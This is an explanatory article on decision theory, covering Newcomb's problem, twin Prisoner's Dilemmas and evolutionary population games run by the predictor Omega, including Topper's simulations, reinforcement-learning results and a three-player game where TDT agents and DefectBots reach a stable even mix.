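# Newcomb-like population games run by Omega as tests of decision theories that reason about copies

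## What are Omega, Newcomb's problem and reasoning about copies?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. In ordinary cases the main theories recommend the same choice. They disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice, or when the agent plays against someone who reasons exactly as it does, and philosophers have devised many thought experiments about such cases. Many of these feature Omega, an imagined predictor that is honest, very rarely wrong, and able to pay out large prizes.

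In a population game, Omega draws players from a large population whose members follow different decision theories. It predicts their choices or confronts them with copies of themselves, and rewards them with money or offspring. We can then see which theory's followers end up richest or most numerous. The games build on two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Newcomb's problem

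The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega has already predicted the choice and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted one-boxing. In the version in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions and flies off before the agent chooses.

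| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, and the agent's choice can't change which column is the true one. The case for one-boxing is that people who took one box received $1,000,000, while those who took both received $1,000. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

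Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act on which, taken as evidence, the expected outcome is best. Suppose that Omega predicts correctly with probability p, whichever way the agent goes. The expected payoffs are then

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2p × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing yields an expected $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, but a predictor barely more accurate than a coin flip is enough. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis gave the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He noted that the average of the predictor's reliability with one-boxers and its reliability with two-boxers, as the agent estimates them,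 has to exceed this threshold, so the two need not be equal.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice does not cause box B's contents, so CDT holds them fixed. If the agent assigns probability q to the box being full, one-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has the same value plus $1,000. Omega's accuracy does not affect this $1,000 difference, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even if Omega never errs.

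### What each theory holds fixed

To evaluate an act it may never perform, an agent has to imagine a world in which it does. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, traces the disagreement between EDT and CDT to how much of the real world the agent carries over into the imagined one. An EDT agent assumes it performs the act and revises every belief correlated with the act, including beliefs about the past. A CDT agent treats the act as independent of its causes and revises only its beliefs about the act's effects.

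Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky (2010) set out in *Timeless Decision Theory*, instead has the agent include in its model the computation it is running to decide. The agent imagines that computation giving a different output and changes whatever depends on the output, including its own act, an accurate prediction of that act and the choice of any copy, while holding everything else fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but someone who sees one can be fairly sure of the other because both machines work out the same sum. An acausal dependence is a link of this kind between two choices, where neither causes the other but one can reason about either through the other.

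In Newcomb's problem, Omega's model of the agent corresponds to the second calculator. A TDT agent therefore one-boxes, as an EDT agent does. Yudkowsky uses a case about chewing gum to distinguish the two theories. In it, 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of other people, but a gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk in both groups. An EDT agent still abstains, because chewing would be evidence that it carries the gene. CDT and TDT agents both chew. The gene does not model the agent's reasoning, so a TDT agent, like a CDT agent, has no reason to treat the gene as depending on its decision.

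Some evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defence": an agent that already notices its craving for gum learns nothing more about its genes from chewing it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so EDT loses the result that made it attractive there. They also note that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing if it had the chance before Omega made its prediction, because the promise would cause Omega to fill the box. It would not bind itself to avoid gum, because the promise would not change its genes. The two problems therefore differ by CDT's own standards, although a CDT agent who arrives after the prediction treats them alike.

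TDT and two close relatives make up the logical decision theories (LDT). One is updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might be in, and in choosing it still takes into account situations that its observations have ruled out. The other is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best.

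### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In these games, a copy is another agent that uses the same decision procedure and has the same relevant information. It need not look like the original or share its memories. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent and its copy in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason alike, and each cares only about its own winnings.

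A CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed and sees that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that the twin cooperates too, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. A TDT agent compares the same two sums because the same computation decides in both rooms, so it never considers an outcome in which the two agents choose differently. A TDT agent facing a CDT agent defects, because the two have no computation in common.

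Copies can be imperfect. In Topper's version, mutual cooperation pays 7 and mutual defection pays 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. If the opponent's choice matches the player's 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. The break-even probability is 0.75, far above 0.5005, because the gain from defecting is much larger here relative to the value of the other player's cooperation.

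The agent's payoffs in the twin dilemma are exactly those in the table for Newcomb's problem, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "box B is full". Lewis had argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. He began with a prisoner who may take a thousand dollars, and who receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand alone. In Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction instead. Lewis argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it, and that nobody need even form a belief about the outcome. It is enough that some process could warrant a prediction. The obvious process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is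 another person in the same predicament. The other prisoner may be a poor replica, but the accuracy of the prediction only has to exceed the threshold of 0.5005.

Lewis was a two-boxer. He held that a prisoner should defect however similar the two prisoners are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because his choice does not affect whether he gets his million. The equivalence therefore does not settle which choice is right, but it makes it hard to justify one-boxing on the grounds that predictors are reliable and then defecting against a good enough copy.

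The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named reasoning about copies "superrationality" in a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Similar reasoning had appeared earlier. In footnotes, Lewis credits Nozick with a dilemma between twins and cites a 1977 paper by Lawrence Davis that defends cooperation between like-minded prisoners. Hofstadter's argument starts from the claim that a valid argument compels everyone who follows it. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. Likewise, if reason dictates an answer to a symmetric dilemma, all perfect reasoners reach it, so either all cooperate or all defect. Everyone does better if all cooperate. Hofstadter called a group of reasoners superrational if each is rational, relies on the others to be rational, and relies on them to rely on one another. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal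 version of this idea.

Hofstadter tried it out on twenty friends. Each sent him a single move, which he played against each of the other nineteen at $3 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection, and $5 and $0 when the moves differed. Universal cooperation would have earned each player $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, explained that his choice could not affect anyone else's and that he might as well treat theirs as fixed, which is how CDT reasons. The result is weak evidence about the argument because his friends were not copies. One of the cooperators had tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to print his name as a defector. But the payoffs show a difficulty with scoring agents in a mixed group, which is that who does better depends on who plays whom.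 Defectors out-earn cooperators within any mixed group, while a group of cooperators alone out-earns a group of defectors alone.

Copies can also follow the same rule and still act differently if the rule involves chance. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but a claim wins only if it is the only one. If all twenty settle on the same definite yes or no, nobody wins. If each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, the chance of exactly one claim is about 38%, and each player's chance of winning is a little under 2%.

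### Omega's separate jobs

In population games, Omega does several jobs that are best considered separately. It predicts choices, which is most of what Newcomb's problem needs. It also copies agents. The twin dilemma needs copies but no predictor, although Lewis's replicas show that one way to predict an agent is to copy it. Finally, Omega selects the players. In Yudkowsky's telling of Newcomb's problem, Omega selects a human being, and the method of selection makes no difference to the puzzle. In a population game the method matters because it determines how often an agent meets its own kind, and what an agent that knows the method should believe about its opponents.

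Omega also gives out the rewards, which need not go to the agent who made the choice. In a comment under Dai's post, Omega asks two people to design one artificial agent each. It has the agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with their source code hidden from each other, and rewards the designers with their agents' total scores. Omega predicts nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter worried that designers who would themselves defect have every reason to build agents that defect, whatever decision theory those agents otherwise follow.

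### Fertility and share

When Omega pays in offspring, results feed back into the population. Two quantities keep track of this. A type's fertility is the expected number of children that an agent of the type leaves each time Omega picks it. Its share is the fraction of the population that belongs to the type. Suppose that Omega picks every agent equally often, that children inherit their parent's type, and that they replace the older generation. A type with share x and fertility f then has, one generation later, the share

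x × f / F

where F is the average fertility, each type weighted by its share. The share grows exactly when f is greater than F. Take a type with fertility 3 that makes up 10% of a population in which everyone else has fertility 2. The average is 2.1, so the type's share rises to 14.3%, and a generation later to 20%. If parents survive alongside their children, the shares move more slowly but in the same direction.

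Whether a type spreads depends only on how its fertility compares with the average, so it can spread even while every agent, including its own members, leaves fewer and fewer children. Suppose Topper's payoffs are numbers of children, and agents are paired at random from a population of CooperateBots and DefectBots, which always cooperate and always defect, respectively. If CooperateBots have share x, their fertility is 7x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 6x, and that of DefectBots is 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x. DefectBots always leave three more children than CooperateBots, so they take over, and as they do so the average falls from nearly 7 towards 4.

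Topper's simulations use a noisier version of the same process. He suggests a population of about 10,000 agents that play about 100 rounds in random pairs. The program then copies 1% of them, favouring high earners, removes 1%, favouring low earners, and reassigns 0.1% to a random type. A rare type can die out by chance even when its fertility is above average, but the random reassignments reintroduce it.

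Testing a decision theory by how well its followers do treats "why aren't you rich?" as a serious objection. Yudkowsky takes it seriously, holding that nobody should call a choice irrational while envying the person who made it. James Joyce, the defender of CDT whom he quotes, replies that a two-boxer can envy the one-boxer's options without endorsing her choice. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that one-boxers mostly leave with a million in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but still calls them irrational. A population game measures which ways of choosing do well under a given Omega, and its bearing on rationality depends on whether that Omega treats the theories fairly.

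## Do one-boxers outcompete two-boxers in a population?

Suppose that Omega plays Newcomb's problem with every member of a large population, some of whom always one-box and the rest of whom always two-box. It studies each player separately and predicts members of either type correctly with probability R. A one-boxer finds the million when Omega is right and a two-boxer finds it when Omega is wrong, so their average winnings are

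- one-boxers: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxers: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

At R = 0.9, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. An EDT agent uses the same formulas to compare its two acts, but here they give the average winnings of two groups of people, which a causal decision theorist has no reason to dispute.

If the number of children is proportional to winnings, a one-boxer has about 8.9 times as many children as a two-boxer. A population that starts with 1% one-boxers has 8% after one generation, 45% after two and 88% after three. Two-boxers can't recover, because Omega's treatment of a player does not depend on what the others do, and a lone two-boxer among one-boxers still averages $101,000. At R = 0.51 the gap narrows to $510,000 against $491,000, so one-boxers still spread, but more slowly. Yudkowsky reports that causal theorists reply that such a predictor merely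 rewards irrational people, but one-boxers take over the population even if that is true.

### A predictor that guesses the majority's choice

Accuracy alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose, in an example not drawn from the published models, that Omega ignores the individual player and predicts that everybody will do what most of the population does. If 90% of the population one-boxes, Omega is right 90% of the time, just as before, but now it fills every box, including the two-boxers'.

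| Omega's method | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies each player, 90% accurate | $900,000 | $101,000 | One-boxers |
| Guesses the majority's choice, most one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-boxers |
| Guesses the majority's choice, most two-box | $0 | $1,000 | Two-boxers |

Two-boxers earn only 0.1% more than one-boxers, so they need about 2,200 generations to grow from 10% of the population to half. Once they are the majority, Omega's guess changes and every opaque box is empty. One-boxers then win nothing, leave no children and disappear within a generation. The remaining two-boxers get $1,000 each, down from about $1 million before Omega's guess changed.

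More generally, let a be the fraction of one-boxers for whom Omega fills the box, and b the fraction of two-boxers. One-boxers come out ahead exactly when a − b is greater than 0.001. The predictor that studies each player has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, while for the majority-guesser a and b are always equal. Lewis's threshold leads to the same conclusion. With a one-boxing majority, the majority-guesser is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average accuracy across the two types is 0.5, just below the required 0.5005. Selection favours one-boxing only if the predictor can tell the types apart, but because the prizes are so unequal, it only has to do so slightly better than chance.

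### Predictors who observe types

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner 2001; article version in *Homo Oeconomicus*, 2003) models two populations, predictors and predictees, whose members meet at random to play a version of Newcomb's problem. There is no Omega in the model. A predictor observes the predictee's type and can predict the predictee's choice from it.

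The predictees differ in how they calculate expected utility. Some use the Backtracking Principle, which takes their own predictability into account. If they consider taking both boxes, they infer that the predictor expected them to, so they one-box. The others use the Disconnection Principle, which ignores their predictability. They treat the prediction as unrelated to their choice, so they two-box. Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours backtracking, given that the predictees are predictable.

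In economists' models of "indirect evolution", agents choose acts by maximising a subjective utility function, and evolution may favour some subjective preferences over others, as DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton explain in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Economists have used the method to study trust, and Albert and Heiner cite Robert Frank's 1987 article on whether a self-interested agent who could choose its own utility function would want one with a conscience. The agents in Albert and Heiner's own model differ in their principle of calculation, which makes it closer to a test of decision theories than a contest between habitual one-boxers and two-boxers would be. The difference would matter more if the agents faced several games, since a backtracker and a habitual one-boxer behave identically in Newcomb's problem alone.

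Albert and Heiner conclude from an explicit causal analysis that one-boxing wins in the model without unusual causal assumptions, such as a choice affecting an earlier prediction. The order of events makes this plausible. The predictee has its type from the start, the predictor observes the type and makes a prediction, and the type later leads the predictee to its choice. The type is therefore a common cause of the prediction and the choice, without backward causation. A defender of CDT can accept this analysis and still take both boxes.

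### Topper's simulations

Topper simulated a competition between decision theories, mainly FDT and CDT, using the noisy reproduction rule described earlier, including its random reassignments. He left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, so we can't tell from the simulations whether FDT has any advantage over EDT.

One of his games is the Transparent Newcomb Problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. Box A always holds the small prize. Box B holds the large prize if and only if the predictor expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only box B. A CDT agent that sees two full boxes takes both. An FDT agent usually leaves the small prize behind, because it treats the prediction as depending on its decision procedure even after it has seen the result. If it sees that box B is empty, it takes box A. With a predictor of accuracy p, the expected winnings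 are

- taking only box B when both are full: p × High + (1 − p) × Low
- taking both when both are full: (1 − p) × (High + Low) + p × Low

With the usual prizes and 90% accuracy, the one-boxer averages $900,100 and the two-boxer averages $101,000. The one-boxer averages $100 more than in the original problem because it collects the small prize whenever the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty.

Topper used prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor, which gives FDT agents 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100 on average. He started with 3,000 agents, half of each type, and had each play 100 times per generation for 100 generations. FDT took over quickly enough that even a population that started with only CDT agents, and gained FDT agents only through the random reassignments, ended up the same way after 200 generations.

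He then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random and ran the game six times for 500 generations. FDT quickly dominated in three of the runs, the lowest accuracy among them being 0.689. The formulas explain this result, because an FDT agent takes only box B when (2p − 1) × High exceeds p × Low. At an accuracy of 0.689, the small prize must be less than about 55% of the large one. Otherwise the FDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, and the two types earn the same. If one draws two prizes independently and puts the larger in box B, the condition holds in about 61% of cases, so three wins out of six is unsurprising.

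Parfit's Hitchhiker is the same problem in a more familiar setting. An agent is stranded in the desert and values dying there at −$1,000,000. A driver offers a lift in return for $1,000, which the agent can pay only once they reach town. Nothing binds the agent to pay, but the driver judges correctly 70% of the time whether the agent is lying, and he drives off if he thinks it is. Once in town, a CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing. Its expected value in the desert is therefore 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) = −$700,000. An FDT agent pays, so its expected value is 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700. It does so without needing the binding commitment that a CDT agent would gladly make if it could. Topper did not simulate the hitchhiker separately. He argues that arriving in town is equivalent to seeing both boxes full, so the Transparent Newcomb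 runs cover both cases.

#### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a noisy signal

Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma has no predictors. Its payoffs are the same as in his twin dilemma (7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection). The players are CDT agents, FDT agents and Cooperators. Before moving, each player receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. CDT agents always defect and Cooperators always cooperate, whatever the signal.

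An FDT agent uses the signal and the share of each type in the population to estimate the chance that its opponent is also an FDT agent. When the three types are equally common, a signal indicating an FDT opponent has a 90% chance of being right. The agent assumes that another FDT agent with the same signal makes the same choice. If FDT agents defect on the other two signals, cooperating on this one is worth 6.16 and defecting 4.30. On the other signals, the opponent is probably not an FDT agent, and defecting is worth more. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 points, CDT agents 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1.

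FDT came to dominate Topper's run of 750 generations with 10,000 agents, and it also did well in six runs of 1,000 generations with random payoffs. In runs of 2,000 generations with weaker signals, FDT agents had no advantage at accuracies of 0.6 and below, because they never found cooperation worthwhile and so behaved exactly like CDT agents. They began to win at an accuracy of about 0.65.

Topper also started with a large CDT majority. FDT still dominated after 1,500 generations, and he concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion while FDT is not. In the usual test, set out in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games* (2012), a population of one type resists an invader if and only if that type does better against itself than the invader does against it. FDT passes because FDT agents average 6.7 against each other, while an invading CDT agent averages only 4.3 against them. CDT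 agents get 4 against each other. A few FDT agents among them hardly ever meet their own kind, so they defect too and also get 4. CDT fails the test only because of this tie, and selection doesn't favor the FDT agents while they are rare. They depend on the random reassignments to become common enough to cooperate with one another. When Topper switched the reassignments off, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one.

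#### How much the code decides in advance

Topper hoped to settle the philosophers' dispute empirically with an evolutionary test. But he worked out what each theory recommends and wrote it into the program, so the runs could not have shown CDT agents learning to one-box, or FDT agents failing to recognise when their choices are linked. The programmer supplies those links in the simulations. Topper acknowledges that nobody has a method for finding them in raw data, and calls this the main open problem for FDT. The Prisoner's Dilemma code links two FDT agents when they receive the same signal. Oddly, as Topper points out, this makes FDT agents defect whenever the signal wrongly identifies the opponent as something else, even when they know the whole population consists of FDT agents.

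The code matters most in Topper's version of the Keynesian beauty contest, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average. A third of the players pick at random, a third use CDT and a third use FDT. Topper has CDT agents ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average, on the grounds that CDT treats their choices as independent of its own. The CDT agents guess 23.68. FDT agents include everybody and guess 21.05, exactly two-thirds of the resulting average. After repeated rounds of selection, the population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

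But a CDT agent can still predict the others' choices, even though it treats its own choice as having no effect on them. If the CDT agents also formed accurate expectations about one another, both groups would guess 20, two-thirds of an average of 30, and FDT would have no advantage. Topper concedes that his CDT agents are "perhaps rather shallow" here, though he expects any causal model they formed of one another to still be imperfect.

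The Transparent Newcomb runs don't depend on such a handicap, since CDT does recommend taking both boxes. Their results match the arithmetic, with some noise. The Prisoner's Dilemma runs are more informative, because the FDT agents' behaviour changes with the make-up of the population, and how a small group fares over a thousand generations is hard to work out by hand.

### Agents that learn from rewards

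An agent can learn from experience which actions bring reward, instead of having a decision theory built in. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such agents fare against a predictor. Reinforcement learning normally models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which may be random. The paper's everyday example is a type of self-driving car that other drivers know to be timid. They cut it off more often because of how it generally drives, whatever it does on a given day.

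In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not the act it will produce. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x. One-boxing then yields 10x on average, and two-boxing yields 10x + 5. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to always one-box, which yields 10.

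The learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other. Suppose it one-boxes 90% of the time. Its estimates approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The opaque box is then full less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher. If the learner's behavior stabilizes, it always two-boxes and gets 5. A population facing the majority-guessing predictor is in the same position. The prediction is the same for both acts, so two-boxing always earns more, but the prediction becomes less favorable as two-boxing spreads.

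Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the actions it estimates to be best, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. Under any other policy, it would eventually find a better action and switch. In their Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to two-box. The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. If it stops experimenting, it may settle on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay.

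The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way that the predictor fails to foresee. A standard learner can then discover that higher rewards follow one-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learners given a version of Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected utility. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent which repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar Newcomb-like problems ends up acting as EDT recommends. Scoring whole policies also favours one-boxing, since a policy of one-boxing earns 10 and a policy of two-boxing earns 5. Selection among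 agents with fixed policies, as in Topper's Newcomb runs, scores whole policies.

Sometimes a learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict its policy, waits in the city where he expects to find it. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its favoured action with a probability close to one can never adopt this policy, so it never settles. Learners that choose more evenly between actions with similar estimated values often reach the right mixture, provided they become decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely fail. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, and the rewards push the learner away whenever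 it comes close to that policy.

Their results also cover play against a copy, where the opponent in a symmetric game draws its action from the learner's own policy. That policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing its choice while the other's stays fixed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection qualifies. With Topper's payoffs, a learner that played against its own policy and settled on a fixed policy would get 4 a round rather than 7, however many rounds it had to notice that its opponent behaved just as it did.

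## How does Omega's three-player game work?

In August 2011, a user named orthonormal on the online forum LessWrong posted a puzzle in which TDT agents cooperate with their copies and still fail to drive out DefectBots. Omega draws three agents at random from a large population, wipes their memories, gives each the source code of the other two, and asks each in private whether it cooperates or defects. Omega doesn't need to predict their choices. Defecting gives an agent 2 children. Cooperating gives it none, but gives each of the other two players 3. Omega then replaces the three players in the population with their children, which are near-copies of their parents with the same decision theory.

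An agent gets 3 children for every other player who cooperates, plus 2 if it defects. Three cooperators get 6 each and three defectors get 2 each. A lone defector gets 8, while a lone cooperator gets none.

Several rules remove ordinary reasons to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same players meet repeatedly, each can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Omega prevents this by wiping the agents' memories. Each agent also cares only about how many children it has, not about its grandchildren, its other relatives in the population or other agents with its decision theory, so it has no reason to make sacrifices for them.

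A CDT agent always defects, because defecting earns it 2 more children whatever the others do. It behaves like a DefectBot in this game, so what follows about DefectBots also applies to CDT agents.

### The same game with two players

If Omega draws only two agents, the payoffs are those of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when the moves differ. A TDT agent that meets a DefectBot gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it defects. If it meets another TDT agent, both make the same choice, so it cooperates to get 3 rather than 2.

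Let q be the share of TDT agents and x = 1 − q the share of DefectBots. The fertilities are

- TDT agents: 3q + 2x = 2 + q
- DefectBots: 2

TDT agents do better than DefectBots whatever their share of the population, so they drive the DefectBots out, though slowly at first. If Omega picks everybody once per generation, TDT agents need about 210 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, but only another 14 to reach 99%. In Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, a few FDT agents among CDT agents had no advantage, because the signal that they had met another FDT agent was too noisy to trust. Here agents can read each other's source code, so TDT agents have a slight advantage even when they are very rare.

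CooperateBots fare worse than DefectBots. A TDT agent defects against a CooperateBot because the CooperateBot cooperates regardless. The TDT agent gets 5 children and the CooperateBot gets none.

### What a TDT agent does in a trio

In the three-player game, a TDT agent's choice depends on how many of the other two players are TDT agents. If it cooperates, the other TDT agents do too, and each gives it 3 children. If it defects, they also defect, and it gets only the 2 children from its own defection. DefectBots give it nothing in either case.

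| The other two players | Children if it cooperates | Children if it defects | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DefectBots | 0 | 2 | Defect |
| One TDT agent, one DefectBot | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Two TDT agents | 6 | 2 | Cooperate |

The comparison relies on symmetry. In a trio of two TDT agents and a DefectBot, each TDT agent faces one agent like itself and one DefectBot. The two have the same relevant information as well as the same decision procedure, so they count as copies, and Hofstadter's argument for superrationality is enough to link their choices. (Critics of the puzzle argued that the choice is harder to derive than this, because an agent's way of choosing also affects whom it is likely to meet.)

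A TDT agent that has read its copy's entire source code can still learn about the copy from its own choice, because it is uncertain what the code will output until it makes its own decision. Yudkowsky discusses a similar puzzle in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, with calculators sent to Mars and Venus. On the usual theory of causal networks, somebody who has inspected both calculators completely before they leave should learn nothing about one from the other. But if that person doesn't know the result of the computation, they can still learn what the Venus calculator shows by reading the one on Mars.

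### The free rider

The trouble comes from the trio with two TDT agents and one DefectBot. Both TDT agents cooperate, because each then gets 3 children instead of the 2 it would get if both defected. But cooperation benefits everybody else in the trio, so each TDT agent also gives 3 children to the DefectBot, which adds its own 2 for a total of 8. In the two-player game, a TDT agent's cooperation benefited only its copy.

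If a cooperator could choose which of the others to benefit, the problem would disappear. TDT agents would give children only to each other, so DefectBots would always get 2 children and would die out, as they do in the two-player game.

We can find the fertilities by comparing what a DefectBot and a TDT agent would each get in the place of an agent that Omega has already picked.

| The other two players | Probability | A DefectBot gets | A TDT agent gets |
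|---|---|---|---|
| Two DefectBots | x² | 2 | 2 |
| One TDT agent, one DefectBot | 2xq | 2 | 3 |
| Two TDT agents | q² | 8 | 6 |

In the middle row, a DefectBot in the vacant place leaves the TDT agent facing two DefectBots, so that agent defects and the DefectBot gets only its own 2. A TDT agent in the same place would have somebody to cooperate with. Weighting each row by its probability gives

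- DefectBots: 2 + 6q²
- TDT agents: 2x² + 6xq + 6q²

Subtracting the first from the second and using x + q = 1 leaves an advantage for TDT agents of

2xq − 2q² = 2q(x − q)

The first term is the 1 extra child that a TDT agent gets in the middle row, and the second is the 2 fewer children it gets in the last row. The terms cancel when x = q, so the two types have equal fertility when each makes up half of the population. When DefectBots are in the majority, x − q is positive and TDT agents spread, whereas when TDT agents are in the majority, x − q is negative and DefectBots spread. The population therefore moves towards an even split from either side, provided both types are present at the start.

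| TDT share | DefectBots' fertility | TDT agents' fertility | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.06 | 2.22 | TDT agents |
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 | Neither |
| 90% | 6.86 | 5.42 | DefectBots |

DefectBots invade much faster than TDT agents do. If DefectBots start as 1% of a population of TDT agents, they make up about 13% of it after 10 generations and 39% after 20. If TDT agents start as 1% of a population of DefectBots, they need about 100 generations to reach 10% and about 20 more to reach 40%. A rare DefectBot nearly always meets two TDT agents and gets the full 8 children, whereas a rare TDT agent gains nothing until it meets another TDT agent.

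Within a trio, a TDT agent never does better than a DefectBot. If there is one TDT agent, every player gets 2. If there are two, each TDT agent gets 3 and the DefectBot gets 8. TDT agents survive because trios with more of them produce more children. Hofstadter's tournament among his friends had the same pattern.

### Why the mixture is stable

Biologists and economists have studied many games of this kind, called public goods games, in which contributors give up some of their own payoff to produce something that also benefits others in the group. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) gives a simple way to find the outcome when there are two types. One lists what a player would gain by being the first type instead of the second when none of the others are the first type, when one is, when two are, and so on. If the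 gains change sign once, from positive to negative, the population has exactly one stable mixture, and neither type can take over completely.

For TDT agents and DefectBots, the table above gives the list 0, +1, −2. Zeros do not count as a change of sign, so the rule applies and the even split is the only stable mixture. If CooperateBots replace the TDT agents, the list becomes −2, −2, −2, because a CooperateBot always gets 2 fewer children than a DefectBot would in its place. By the same rule, the CooperateBots die out. DefectBots can coexist with TDT agents only because TDT agents cooperate in some trios but not in others.

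A game that Peña and colleagues take from the economics literature has the same gains. In it, every member of a group receives a good only if enough members volunteer, and the volunteers give something up only if the good is produced. Suppose there are three players, at least two must volunteer, the good is worth 3 to each player and each volunteer gives up 2. The gain from volunteering is then 0, +1 or −2 when zero, one or two others volunteer, respectively. It is −2 in the last case because a third volunteer gives up 2 and adds nothing. A TDT agent behaves much like such a volunteer, since it forgoes its own 2 children only when another TDT agent does the same.

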